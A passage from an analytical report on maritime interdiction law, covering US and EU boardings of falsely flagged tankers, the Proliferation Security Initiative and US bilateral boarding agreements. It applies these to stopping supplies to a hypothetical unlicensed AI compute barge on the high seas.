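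The forfeiture case is close to a pure test of the two theories because the government's complaint did not allege that the ship or its cargo had any link to the United States, according to Reed Smith's *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*. The owner, Windward Shipmanagement, moved in April 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the court had not ruled when Reed Smith wrote. A ruling might not settle the question of international law, since the judge could decide on American constitutional grounds alone.

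### The *Bella 1*, or *Marinera*

US forces tried to board a second tanker, the *Bella 1*, in the Caribbean on December 20, 2025. The US government said the ship was flying a false flag and was under a judicial seizure order. The flag was again Guyana's, though accounts differ on whether Guyana had cancelled the registration or never granted one. The ship refused to stop and headed into the Atlantic, and the Coast Guard followed.

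The ship was renamed the *Marinera* during the chase. The crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and by January 1 the ship appeared in Russia's register. Russia sent a diplomatic note asking the United States to end the pursuit. On January 7 US forces boarded and seized the ship about 190 miles south of Iceland, with British surveillance support. The White House said the ship had been "deemed stateless" after flying a false flag. Britain's defence secretary said that a stateless ship could be intercepted "and subjected to the law of the interdicting state", which is what the Any State Theory holds.

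Defenders of the boarding argue that the ship never became Russian. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the United States maintains that the registration did not comply with Article 92, and that it could treat the ship as stateless because the ship had earlier sailed under a false flag, had refused to stop and had a history of evading sanctions. Jennifer Parker of the Lowy Institute also thought the boarding was likely lawful, because in her view the ship was not lawfully registered. But she conceded that online registration leaves it unclear whether the ship had formally become Russian by then.

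The critics start from the rule that each state decides which ships to register. Russia repeatedly said that the *Marinera* was entitled to fly the Russian flag. McLaughlin therefore finds the seizure's legality "difficult to sustain", and Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues call the seizure illegal. They add that even if the ship was stateless for a couple of days around New Year, it may no longer have been stateless a week later.

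The long chase does not help the American case either. The Convention's right of hot pursuit lets a coastal state follow a ship onto the high seas only if the chase begins in that state's own waters after a suspected breach of its laws. This chase began off the Caribbean islands, probably in the zone of Antigua and Barbuda.

On the public facts, the critics have the better argument. The United States had good grounds for a visit on December 20 but had probably lost them by January 7. McLaughlin allows that Russia might have muted its protest in confidential talks, and Russia's public response was mild. A weak protest may explain why the seizure succeeded, but it is not a legal ground for boarding.

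### European boardings

By late February 2026, US forces had seized nine more tankers after the *Skipper*, according to Argus Media's *US asks court to allow sale of Venezuela cargo, tanker* (2026). European governments were meanwhile boarding ships in Russia's "shadow fleet", the aging tankers with obscure owners that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. These governments have usually released the ships.

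| Ship | Boarded | By | Problem with the flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skipper* | December 10, 2025 | United States | Guyana denied registering it | Taken to Texas, forfeiture case pending when last reported |
| *Marinera* | January 7, 2026 | United States | Washington rejected its Russian registration | Seized |
| *Grinch* | January 22, 2026 | France | Suspected false flag | Owner paid a penalty, ship released February 17 |
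| *Toa Payoh* | August 3, 2026 | Italy, for the EU | Claimed Cameroon, which had suspended its international registry | Sailed on |
| *Midag* | November 13, 2026 | EU mission | False flag | Sailed on |
| *Soufia 1* | December 1, 2026 | Spain, for the EU | No valid flag | Sailed on |

IRINI, a naval mission created in 2020 to enforce the arms embargo on Libya, has carried out most of the EU's boardings. Since March 2026 its mandate has included a "right of visit for flag verification", according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet*. In *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, Schuler (2026) reported that EU missions had boarded six tankers by the end of August. The master of the *Toa Payoh* refused to cooperate, so an Italian frigate sent its boarding team by helicopter, according to Maritime Optima's *EUNAVFOR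 Frigate Thaon di Revel Boards Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker Toa Payoh*.

The *Midag* is an example of how a tanker becomes subject to boarding without permission. In May it loaded at a Russian oil terminal as the *Midas*, under Panama's flag. The United States sanctioned it on May 19 for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had been renamed the *Midag* and was flying a false Zimbabwean flag, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026). EU forces confirmed the false flag in November, and two days later the ship was north of Algeria, still heading west.

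These releases are weak evidence for the Nexus State Theory. IRINI's mandate is to verify flags and collect information, so its officers may have let the ships go for lack of orders, not because they thought international law required it. National authorities have gone further. France held the *Grinch* for 26 days, and Sweden arrested the *Jin Hui*'s captain on suspicion of using false documents.

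India went further in February 2026, when its coast guard seized three tankers about 100 nautical miles off Mumbai. The police complaint in one case invoked Indian customs, petroleum and shipping laws. Agarwal doubts that those laws apply so far from shore, unless any state may apply all its laws to a stateless ship. One of the three tankers was reportedly registered in Iran, and nobody had publicly contested its flag.

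On December 4, 2026, more than 20 governments agreed in Paris to increase coordinated boardings and share more intelligence. The agreement creates no new power to seize ships, and the United States was not on the published list of supporters, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026).

### Reflagging to Russia

Shipowners can respond to all this by getting a valid flag from a government that will not cooperate. At the end of May 2026, 148 active ships of the shadow fleet flew the Russian flag, according to Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock's Kyiv School of Economics analysis, *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia*. These ships carried over 20% of the fleet's oil, or around 800,000 barrels a day. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock say ships moved to the Russian flag because Western diplomats persuaded reputable registries to drop sanctioned ships, and Western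 navies then made it risky to sail without a flag.

The autumn boardings showed that stateless tankers were still a problem, so the conclusion that it had "largely disappeared" was too strong. But a tanker that joins Russia's register has a nationality, so a warship can no longer board it as stateless under Article 110. Reflagging also raises the danger of a clash with Russia. When Estonia's navy tried to stop the *Jaguar*, a tanker without a valid flag, Russia sent a fighter jet into Estonian airspace, and Estonia did not board the ship.

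Moscow had long avoided putting these ships under its own flag because doing so has drawbacks. The EU bars all Russian-flagged ships from its ports, without having to list each one, and buyers can no longer pretend not to know whose oil they are getting. As flag state, Russia also owes other countries effective control over the ships' safety and pollution. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock suggest that states could bring legal claims or take countermeasures if Russia neglects these duties, but either would take far longer than a boarding.

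### A supply ship or data center without a valid flag

Suppose a freighter is carrying the 38 containers of racks from the earlier example to a barge on the high seas. The ship claims to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denies it, so any navy may board and check its papers. If the officers only photograph the certificates, as IRINI's usually do, the accelerators will still reach the barge, a few hours late.

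To keep a stateless ship's cargo, the boarding state would need a domestic law against the shipment. Under the Any State Theory, that law would be enough. The Nexus State Theory also requires a connection between the state and the ship. The United States might point to an American owner or crew, but a country with no connection would have to let the ship go. An American-made chip is a less certain connection, since the usual examples concern the ship and its people. The cargo's owner might also have a government willing to protest, even though the ship is stateless.

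An operator with more than $1.1 billion of accelerators to move would probably not choose such a ship, because ordinary carriers have valid flags and insurance. The tankers lost theirs after governments sanctioned them and pressured registries. Governments could do the same to ships that serve unlicensed clusters, but they would have to identify each ship first, and it might make only one delivery.

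Fuel is a better target because falsely flagged tankers already exist and would return repeatedly. The *Toa Payoh*, at 51,000 deadweight tons, is about the size of the diesel tanker in the earlier example. If the barge had only 18 days of gas in its tanks and one supply ship, temporarily detaining that ship for as long as France held the *Grinch* would shut the barge down.

A warship could also board the data center itself if it counts as a ship and has no valid flag. On the Any State Theory, the boarding state could then switch it off and tow it away if its own law allowed. If the data center counts as an installation, the gap that McDonough Monroy pointed out applies. The gap seems deliberate, because Article 109, on broadcasting, names ships and installations separately. A government could argue that a stateless installation, like a stateless ship, has no state to protect it, so boarding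 it would wrong no one, but the Convention does not say so.

The barge's owners could also fix their mistake by registering it under a new flag. The *Bella 1* appeared in Russia's register within 12 days of the first attempt to board it. Changing flags would be easier for a moored barge, because the ban on doing so applies during a voyage or in a port of call, and a barge at its permanent site is arguably in neither situation. The new flag state would take on duties concerning safety, crew and pollution, but none concerning the number of accelerators aboard. A port ban like the EU's would have little effect on a barge that never enters port, though it could hinder supply ships under the same flag.

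## How the Proliferation Security Initiative works and what it has stopped

The right of visit let Spanish forces board the *So San* in December 2002, but it gave nobody a right to keep the missiles they found. The United States responded by launching the Proliferation Security Initiative less than six months later. Governments that join the initiative gain no new powers for their navies but promise to use the powers they already have, most of which apply in their own ports and to their own ships.

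### The *So San*

US intelligence had tracked the *So San*, a freighter bound for Yemen, since it left North Korea. On December 9 the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted it in the Arabian Sea at the US government's request. The captain refused to stop, so the boarding party came by helicopter. The party found 15 Scud ballistic missiles, 15 conventional warheads, 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket fuel and 85 barrels of unidentified chemicals under a load of cement. This inventory comes from National Institute Press' *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a study by former US officials who helped set up the initiative.

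Accounts differ on why the ship counted as stateless. The National Institute Press study says it flew no flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls it North Korean-flagged, but adds that North Korea's register contained no ship of that name. Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005) reports that it was registered in Cambodia. Under any of these accounts, the *Navarra* had good reason to check the ship's nationality, though a valid Cambodian registration would have ended the right of visit.

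Spain handed the freighter to the United States, which escorted it toward the military base at Diego Garcia. Yemen, whose embassy had earlier denied that its government had bought any Scuds from North Korea, protested that the missiles were its property. On December 11, the United States let the ship continue to Yemen with its full cargo. The White House spokesman said that international law did not prohibit Yemen from accepting the missiles. The United States could stop and search the ship, he said, but had "no clear authority to seize" the shipment.

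Politics also played a part. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, Belcher (2011) writes that Washington valued Yemen as a partner against terrorism and accepted its assurances about how it would use the missiles. Spanish officials were baffled, because they apparently thought hiding the missiles from the cargo manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation.

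### From a speech to a pledge

President Bush announced the initiative in Krakow on May 31, 2003, saying that governments needed "the means and authority" to seize weapons of mass destruction in transit. They already had most of the means, and Belcher describes how US officials considered getting the authority. Under Secretary of State John Bolton apparently favored boarding suspect ships without the flag state's permission and hoping that other countries would come to accept the practice, but other governments might have treated such boardings as acts of war. A new treaty would have taken years, and the United States had little influence over amendments to the Convention on the Law of the Sea because it had not ratified the convention.

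They settled on a political pledge instead. The United States approached Britain and Australia first, then France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. It left out Russia and China because it expected them to weaken the text or ignore it later. Bush gave his speech before any text existed. According to Belcher, the initiative was therefore partly a bluff at first, meant to frighten smugglers immediately.

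The negotiations that followed were heated. France wanted more references to international law and more time. Bolton answered that a nonbinding text would be easy to change later, though he never intended to do so. He also told the group that he would publish the principles as they stood and that any government could withdraw. None did, and the Statement of Interdiction Principles came out on September 4, just over three months after the speech.

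The founders moved quickly by giving up the new authority that Bush had asked for. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the *So San* case would necessarily have ended differently if the initiative had already existed. Yemen would still have been a lawful buyer, and Spain and the United States would still have needed a legal basis for confiscating the missiles.

### An activity without an organization

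Participants describe the initiative as "an activity not an organization". It has no secretariat, no budget of its own and no procedure for voting on an interdiction. A government joins by endorsing the Statement of Interdiction Principles. One official told the National Institute Press interviewers that the initiative's operations were "multinational, not multilateral". When one participant learns of a shipment, it acts alone or alerts others that have the ships and legal authority to help.

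The founders at first set policy as a core group, but governments that joined later resented their second-class status, and the core group stopped meeting after March 2004. Since then, the Operational Experts Group has done most of the regular work. It consists of military, customs, police, intelligence and legal officials from the more active states. The Proliferation Security Initiative's official overview puts the group's size at 21 states, but its *Operational Experts Group* page gives 20. The difference may be Russia, which joined the initiative in 2004 and suspended its participation in 2022, according to TASS's *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative*.

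The experts plan exercises. Navies practice boarding ships that carry mock weapons cargo, while officials practice sharing intelligence and finding a legal basis for the search. Participants held 37 exercises in the first six years, but the annual number fell from nine in 2004 to five in 2008, and the National Institute Press study warned of "initiative fatigue". The exercises have continued, and in December 2025 experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Pacific Shield 25, which combined boarding practice off the Boso Peninsula with customs and police exercises in Tokyo Bay, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*.

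The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 entries, and the participants in the Tokyo exercise gave the same total a year later. The list includes the leading open registries (Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands) and two of the leading shipowning countries (Greece and Japan). China is not on it. Endorsement is weak evidence of what a government will do, because a state can endorse the Statement without ever joining an exercise or searching a ship.

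### What participants promise in each place

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018) covers weapons of mass destruction, the missiles and other systems that deliver them, and "related materials". Participants promise not to carry such cargo for states or groups "of proliferation concern", and to stop people under their jurisdiction from carrying it. Their other promises depend on where the cargo is.

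| Where the cargo is | What participants promise to do |
|---|---|
| In their own ports | Inspect suspect ships and aircraft that use the port as a transfer point, and seize the cargo |
| Near their own coast | Stop or search suspect ships in the territorial sea and the contiguous zone, and seize the cargo |
| On a ship flying their own flag, outside other states' territorial seas | Board, search and seize, on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause |
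| On a ship flying their own flag that another state wants to board | "Seriously consider" giving permission |
| In their own airspace | Order suspect aircraft to land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance |

A state's legal power to keep these promises is greatest in port, where it can make a search a condition of entry and its customs officers can open containers while the ship is tied up and the crew cannot leave. Its powers are narrower at sea. The contiguous zone, which extends up to 24 nautical miles (44 kilometers) from the coast, is mainly for enforcing customs, immigration and similar laws. Foreign ships may pass through the territorial sea as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security, a right known as innocent passage. A freighter carrying centrifuge parts through these waters to a third country might not be breaking any local law.

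Officials therefore look for some other violation. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "broken tail-light scenario", after the police officer who stops a car for a faulty light and then looks for something more serious. *Fact Sheet* (Kane and Reif, 2013) gives the example of a customs violation, which can justify stopping the ship and seizing its cargo.

The Statement neither commits nor authorizes participants to board a foreign ship on the high seas without permission. Panama can search any Panamanian ship there, but it has no navy patrolling the Indian Ocean, so in practice another country's navy would do the search with Panama's consent. The Statement commits Panama only to "seriously consider" consenting, so it can refuse. The United States has since signed separate treaties with 11 states, mostly open registries, to settle the procedure in advance.

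Every specific action in the Statement also applies only as far as a participant's own laws and international obligations allow. A state with no law against carrying missile parts could endorse the Statement and still have to release a shipment found in its own port. Participants promise to review their laws for such gaps, and some have. The National Institute Press study cites Singapore, a major transfer port, as a prime example.

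### The *BBC China*

The initiative's best-known case came within weeks of the Statement. In early October 2003, American and British officials told Germany and Italy that the *BBC China* was carrying parts to Libya for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several governments. Khan's associates had made them at a secret factory in Malaysia and sent them through Dubai.

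The tip was useful only because a country could act on it. The National Institute Press study calls the ship German-flagged, which would have let Germany board it anywhere on the high seas. The Congressional Research Service describes it only as German-owned. If it flew another country's flag, Germany had no special authority over it at sea. Either way, American officials could ask the German company that ran the ship to divert it, and they reportedly did.

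After passing through the Suez Canal, the *BBC China* went to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors searched it and found the parts. Because the owner cooperated, no warship had to chase or board the freighter. In port, Italian officials could examine the containers under their own authority, with cranes and customs staff at hand.

The four governments kept the centrifuge parts from reaching Libya by seizing them. In other cases officials have returned the cargo to the exporting country. In February 2007, for example, port authorities in an unnamed state seized American-made equipment that was bound for Syria and could be used to test missile components, then returned it to the United States. Returning goods lets the port state avoid a prosecution, but an exporter that was part of the scheme gets another chance to ship them.

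A freighter carrying accelerators could be stopped in the same way, because a commercial shipping company with hundreds of customers has little reason to risk its insurance and port access over 38 containers. The method would fail if the data center's operator owned the ship, because the operator would then decide whether to divert it.

### The *M/V Light*

In 2011 the United States suspected that the *M/V Light*, a Belize-flagged ship, was carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize, which had endorsed the Statement and signed a boarding treaty with the United States in 2005, gave permission to board. The ship returned to North Korea without delivering its cargo.

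Belcher, writing a few weeks later, says US forces did not use the permission, for political reasons. Kane and Reif say US naval forces "intercepted" the ship and forced it to return. These accounts are compatible if a warship confronted the *Light* without boarding it. Kane and Reif also state as fact that the ship was carrying missile technology, but if nobody searched it, that remains an intelligence assessment.

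Close attention from a warship and a cooperative flag state were enough to turn the ship around, which is encouraging for a navy that wants to avoid a fight. However, North Korea kept whatever was on board and could send it again by another route. Turning back a shipment of accelerators this way would delay it at most, but turning back a fuel delivery might force a barge with small fuel tanks to shut down.

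### The official record

US officials have released several totals, but none came with a list of cases that would let anyone check it. In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. Under Secretary of State Robert Joseph counted roughly two dozen occasions between April 2005 and April 2006. A month after giving that figure, he said the initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments. A former senior official told the National Institute Press interviewers that the total was about 50 by 2009, counting operations that the states taking part had consciously connected with the initiative.

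The figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and may use different definitions. They also include shipments that never reached a port or a ship. In 2008 the United States described five cases to other participants. *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, and the National Institute Press study both summarize these cases.

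| Date | Cargo and destination | How governments stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor program | A European government refused an export license |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran | A country on the route stopped them and returned them to the supplier's country |
| February 2007 | Equipment for testing missile parts, for Syria | Port authorities seized it |
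| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, used to make rocket propellant, for Iran | An Asian government sent it back after it was diverted to a port there |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile parts, from North Korea to Syria | A country refused overflight and the flight did not take place |

None of these cases involved a boarding on the high seas. The US government chose which cases to describe, so they may not be typical, and a navy might prefer to keep its boardings secret. But the pattern fits the Statement, which relies most heavily on governments' powers within their own territory.

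Officials give two reasons for the secrecy. Publishing details could expose intelligence sources, and some governments will help only if nobody hears about it. Acting Under Secretary John Rood said in 2008 that it can be easier for countries to act "if the results will not be publicized". This is plausible, particularly for a small state that trades with Iran or North Korea. The secrecy also means that outsiders must rely on totals from officials with an interest in the initiative's success.

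### Whether the initiative caused the seizures

The arms control journalist Wade Boese argued in 2005 that the initiative did not cause the *BBC China* seizure. Germany and other countries had stopped weapons shipments before 2003, and the Statement gave them no new powers or duties. Others have said that the seizure was part of a separate intelligence operation against Khan's network.

The National Institute Press study replies that this objection misunderstands the initiative's purpose, which was to make governments more willing to use their existing powers. Its best evidence is an interview with a German official, who said Berlin did not need to deliberate specially over the American and British request because it had just committed itself to this kind of action. But a former US official acknowledged that much of the cooperation used older channels between the governments, and the study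 concedes that it is hard to say whether the interdiction would have happened without the initiative.

On this evidence, the initiative probably sped up Germany's decision. Germany is much less likely to have needed it, since all four governments were close allies and the cargo was destined for a secret nuclear program. A better test would be a case where a government without such an alliance, and with something to lose, acted because of its pledge. Belize's permission in 2011 comes closer, but Belize also had its treaty with Washington.

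Claims about the seizure's effect on Libya are harder to support. Two months after it, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. US officials have cited the seizure as a factor, and it did make it much harder for Libya to deny what it had been buying. But Libyan envoys had approached Britain about the weapons programs in March 2003, before Bush's speech, and Libya also wanted relief from sanctions at the time. The seizure therefore cannot have started the talks, though it may have hurried the decision or made the disclosure more complete.

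Supporters also credit the initiative with deterring shipments. Denmark's ambassador to the United States said in 2005 that missile shipments had fallen significantly since the initiative began. Every official interviewed for the National Institute Press study agreed that it had a powerful deterrent effect, though they had all worked on it. The Congressional Research Service points out that even a rise in interdictions would be hard to interpret, because it could result from better intelligence or more smuggling.

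The evidence that smugglers adapted is more specific. According to the same officials, they began to avoid the ports and waters of participating states, make sure their ships flew valid flags, choose registries that had no boarding treaty with the United States, and move their most sensitive cargo by air. These changes added expense and delay, but they also meant that most of the promises in the Statement no longer applied to the shipments.

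### Criticisms of the initiative

China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia questioned the initiative's legality at first. According to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, Indonesia turned down a personal request from Rice in March 2006, saying the initiative conflicted with the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The initiative as written does not conflict with the Convention, because the Statement requires participants to follow international law. But the suspicion was reasonable, because the initiative's chief American negotiator apparently wanted to board ships without permission, and the United States still has not ratified the Convention that it asks others to trust it to follow. Belcher thinks ratification would show whether the legal objection was sincere or a cover for other objections.

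A second complaint, that the initiative is selective, is better founded. The participants in each operation decide for themselves who is "of proliferation concern". The founders debated naming countries and decided not to, partly because smugglers use private companies whose identities change. This keeps the initiative flexible, but it also lets governments treat friendly countries leniently, as the United States had done with Yemen in 2002. Government ships and aircraft are also exempt from interdiction, so the initiative could not have stopped the Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in the summer of 2002.

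Egypt controls the Suez Canal and Indonesia borders the Strait of Malacca, but neither has endorsed the Statement, which leaves gaps along the main shipping routes. China, India, Pakistan, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa have not endorsed it either. Supporters answer that governments can cooperate without joining. India has observed exercises, and Indonesia said in 2006 that it might take part case by case. Malaysia, an early critic and the site of Khan's centrifuge factory, joined in 2014. China's absence is harder to make up for because China was a major source of the dual-use goods that participants were trying to stop.

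There is no agreed way to measure the initiative's success. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the State and Defense Departments develop indicators of its results, and a 2007 law requires them to report to Congress on their plans. Belcher suggests that participants report their operations to one another with the sensitive details removed. This would help them learn from failures without publishing anything, but outsiders still could not check the claims.

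### A version for computing hardware

Governments could copy most of this design quickly. A group of leaders could announce that they intended to stop ships at sea that were carrying supplies to unlicensed clusters, and officials could publish a short statement of principles a few months later. Each participant would name an office to take urgent requests, promise to search its own ports and ships, and consider other participants' requests to board its ships. Customs officers and navies could then practice on a freighter loaded with mock server racks.

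The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are central to making accelerators or the machines that produce them, have already endorsed the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles, and so have the three largest ship registries. Taiwan, where most advanced accelerators are made, is not listed as an endorser, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it has taken part in interdictions of weapons materials. An informal pledge suits Taiwan because many governments that do not recognize it as a state could cooperate with it without signing a treaty.

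Suspect shipments might also be easier to find, because a large barge moored on the high seas would be visible from satellites. Analysts could watch which ships visited it and trace them back to their ports, whereas American and British intelligence had to discover that a particular set of crates was going from Malaysia to Libya. Analysts would still have to identify the first delivery of accelerators before it arrived.

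Participants could not simply apply the existing Statement to such a barge. An accelerator bound for a nuclear weapons laboratory might count as "related material", but one bound for a commercial AI cluster would not. In a joint statement on its 20th anniversary, the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) listed AI among technologies that could make it harder to prevent the spread of weapons, but it did not propose stopping shipments of AI chips.

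The most serious problem would be the lack of an agreed ban. The founders of the 2003 initiative could rely on treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that almost every country had joined, and on lists of sensitive goods that groups of exporting countries had already drawn up. No such ban covers computing clusters, so, as with the *So San*, inspectors could find the racks and still have to let them continue to the barge.

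Each participant would have to pass a law against supplying an unlicensed cluster. Those laws would need similar definitions, or an operator would ship through whichever country defined the offense most narrowly. The participants would also have to agree on whose clusters to stop. In 2003 the initiative's participants shared a view of North Korea and Iran, but an unlicensed barge might belong to a company from one of their own countries, with investors and customers in several others.

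Belcher recommends nonbinding agreements when governments are already close to consensus and need political momentum, and advises against them when they would require a controversial new reading of the law. Stopping a lawful commercial cargo on its way to a lawfully registered barge would require such a reading. If governments first agreed on a licensing rule, a nonbinding pledge could help them enforce it in their own ports and on their own ships, but China could still supply a barge from its own shipyards, on its own vessels.

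## Bilateral agreements that arrange permission to board in advance

A government that endorses the Statement of Interdiction Principles promises only to "seriously consider" another state's request to board one of its ships. A freighter traveling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles (667 kilometers) each day that officials spend deciding. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 states. These agreements set in advance which office receives a request, what the request must contain and how quickly the government must answer. Some also grant permission automatically if no answer comes.

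### Why the United States approached open registries

In early 2004 the Proliferation Security Initiative had 14 full participants, but most of the world's merchant tonnage was registered in other countries. Liberia signed a boarding agreement in February and Panama in May. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Panama Agree on Boarding Rules for Ships Suspected of Carrying WMD*, Panama had nearly 5,000 oceangoing ships on its register and Liberia about 1,500, and these two registries and the fleets of the 14 participants together accounted for almost half of world tonnage.

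Officials also worried that open registries supervised their ships loosely and let owners change flags easily. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimated that ships under flags of convenience made over 70% of the reported sea transfers of destabilizing military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics during the previous two decades. The most common of these flags were those of Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras. The United States has boarding agreements for weapons materials with all of these countries except Honduras.

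The 70% figure is weak evidence that smugglers favored these registries. More than 70% of commercial ships fly a flag other than their owner's, according to the same Congressional Research Service report, so smugglers may have used the registries about as often as everyone else did. The registries are large enough that their consent is worth having either way.

### The drug-smuggling model

The US Coast Guard already had similar arrangements for catching drug smugglers, so American officials did not have to invent the procedure. A 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking encourages states to make such arrangements. The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* gives the terms of Panama's, which dates from February 2002. If American officers meet a suspected smuggling ship under Panama's flag on the high seas, they ask a Panamanian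 liaison office to verify its registration. Panama has two hours to answer, after which the Americans may board and search.

The arrangement also created a "shiprider" program, in which an officer from one country travels on the other's patrol vessel and keeps the legal authority of their home country. For example, a Panamanian officer aboard an American cutter in Panama's waters can order a search under Panamanian law, and the American crew helps if asked.

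In May 2004 the two governments amended this arrangement through the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama*. The agreement consists mostly of added definitions, which extend the existing procedure to weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. The amendment applied provisionally from the day of signature and entered into force that December.

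The boarding procedure carried over easily, but the cargo is harder to judge. Cocaine is illegal almost everywhere, whereas a boarding party that finds vacuum pumps also has to work out who ordered them and why. Accelerators are more like the pumps, since lawful and unlicensed data centers may use identical chips.

### The eleven partners

The Congressional Research Service lists the partners as of 2018. The table gives the date of each agreement and its rule for when the flag state does not answer a boarding request.

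| Partner | Signed | Time to answer | If the partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | February 11, 2004 | 2 hours | Permission to board |
| Panama | May 12, 2004 | 2 hours from receipt | Permission to board and search |
| Marshall Islands | August 13, 2004 | 4 hours from acknowledgment | Permission to board and search |
| Croatia | June 1, 2005 | 4 hours from receipt in writing | No permission |
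| Cyprus | July 25, 2005 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Belize | August 4, 2005 | 2 hours from acknowledgment | Permission in stages, after an attempt to make contact |
| Malta | March 15, 2007 | Not confirmed | No permission, according to a press report |
| Mongolia | October 23, 2007 | 2 hours from receipt | Permission to board and search |
| Bahamas | August 11, 2008 | 2 hours to confirm nationality | No provision |
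| Antigua and Barbuda | April 26, 2010 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | May 11, 2010 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Malta's signing date comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Weapons : proliferation : agreement between the United States of America and Malta* (2011), and the two 2010 dates come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011). The Bahamas agreement was still not in force in February 2011.

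At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45% of the world's merchant tonnage. Malta, the Bahamas and Cyprus together have had perhaps 8% in recent years, and the other five partners around 1% at most. The eleven partners therefore have roughly half of world tonnage, or slightly more.

That is broad coverage for eleven treaties, but they would be easier to avoid than it suggests. A smuggler needs only one ship, and thousands sail under flags not covered by an agreement, including those of Singapore and Hong Kong, which have large registries. The 38 containers of racks for a 50-megawatt barge would fit on a very small freighter.

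### A boarding under the Marshall Islands agreement

Suppose an American destroyer meets a freighter in the Indian Ocean that claims to be registered in the Marshall Islands. The destroyer's officers have a tip that the freighter is carrying centrifuge parts to a secret enrichment plant. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* sets out the terms that apply.

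The agreement covers shipments of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, their delivery systems and "related materials". These materials can be any goods or technology "related to and destined for use in" making, using or delivering such weapons. The cargo must also be going to or from a state or group that is, or is believed to be, seeking these weapons or trading in them. Centrifuge parts would qualify if they were going to a secret enrichment plant, but not if they were going to a buyer with no weapons program.

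The officers need reasonable grounds to suspect a ship. The agreement covers only ships in commercial or private use, which excludes government ships on official business. It applies anywhere beyond a state's territorial sea, including in other countries' exclusive economic zones. Some leased ships are exempt. In a bareboat charter, the customer leases a ship without its crew and may register it temporarily in another country. If that country is not a party to the agreement, the Americans cannot use the agreement to board the ship, even though it remains on the Marshall Islands' register.

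To request permission to board a Marshall Islands ship, the US Coast Guard's commandant, or an officer designated by the commandant, contacts the Marshall Islands' commissioner of maritime affairs. The request should give the ship's name, position, home port, origin and destination, its permanent identification number if available, and the basis for suspicion. The Americans may make the request orally but must confirm it by fax or email. The agreement sets no standard of proof and does not require them to hand over the intelligence itself. Croatia and Cyprus negotiated stricter agreements, which call for "sufficiently reliable information".

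When the United States asks to board a ship, the Marshall Islands commissioner's office must acknowledge the request immediately and then has four hours to say whether the ship is on its register. If it is, the Marshall Islands may search the ship with its own officers, let the Americans search it, join them or refuse. It is unlikely to send its own officers in practice, because its designated force is the national police. If the office cannot verify the registration in time, it may authorize the boarding anyway or deny that the ship is Marshallese. After a denial, the Americans can treat the ship as stateless and board it under the right of visit.

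**Search and detention.** With permission, the boarding party may search the ship, its cargo and the people aboard. If the party finds evidence, the Marshall Islands may authorize the party to detain all of them while it waits for instructions. The Americans must take care not to endanger lives, must avoid undue delay, and must let the master contact the owner or the flag state.

Under its agreement with the United States, the Marshall Islands keeps the first right to confiscate the cargo and to arrest and prosecute people. It may waive this right, by telephone if necessary with a written note to follow, and let American law apply. Belize's agreement has no waiver clause and reserves jurisdiction to the flag state. These clauses settle which country may enforce its law, but they do not create any offence.

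Boarding teams may carry weapons, but they may use force only to protect themselves and their vessels or when someone obstructs them, and only as much as is reasonably necessary. Permission to board includes permission to use force within these limits, so a ship's master cannot end the operation by blocking the ladder.

If the search finds nothing and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner can claim for damage or undue delay under the law of the country that carried out the boarding. The agreement creates no tribunal or compensation fund. Croatia's agreement lets claimants choose which of the two governments to approach.

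The terms are reciprocal, so Marshallese police could ask to board an American freighter, though hardly anyone expects them to. The agreement gives no rights to a French or Japanese warship unless the Marshall Islands extends them to that country, which a separate article allows. Panama and Mongolia accepted similar clauses.

### When the flag state does not answer

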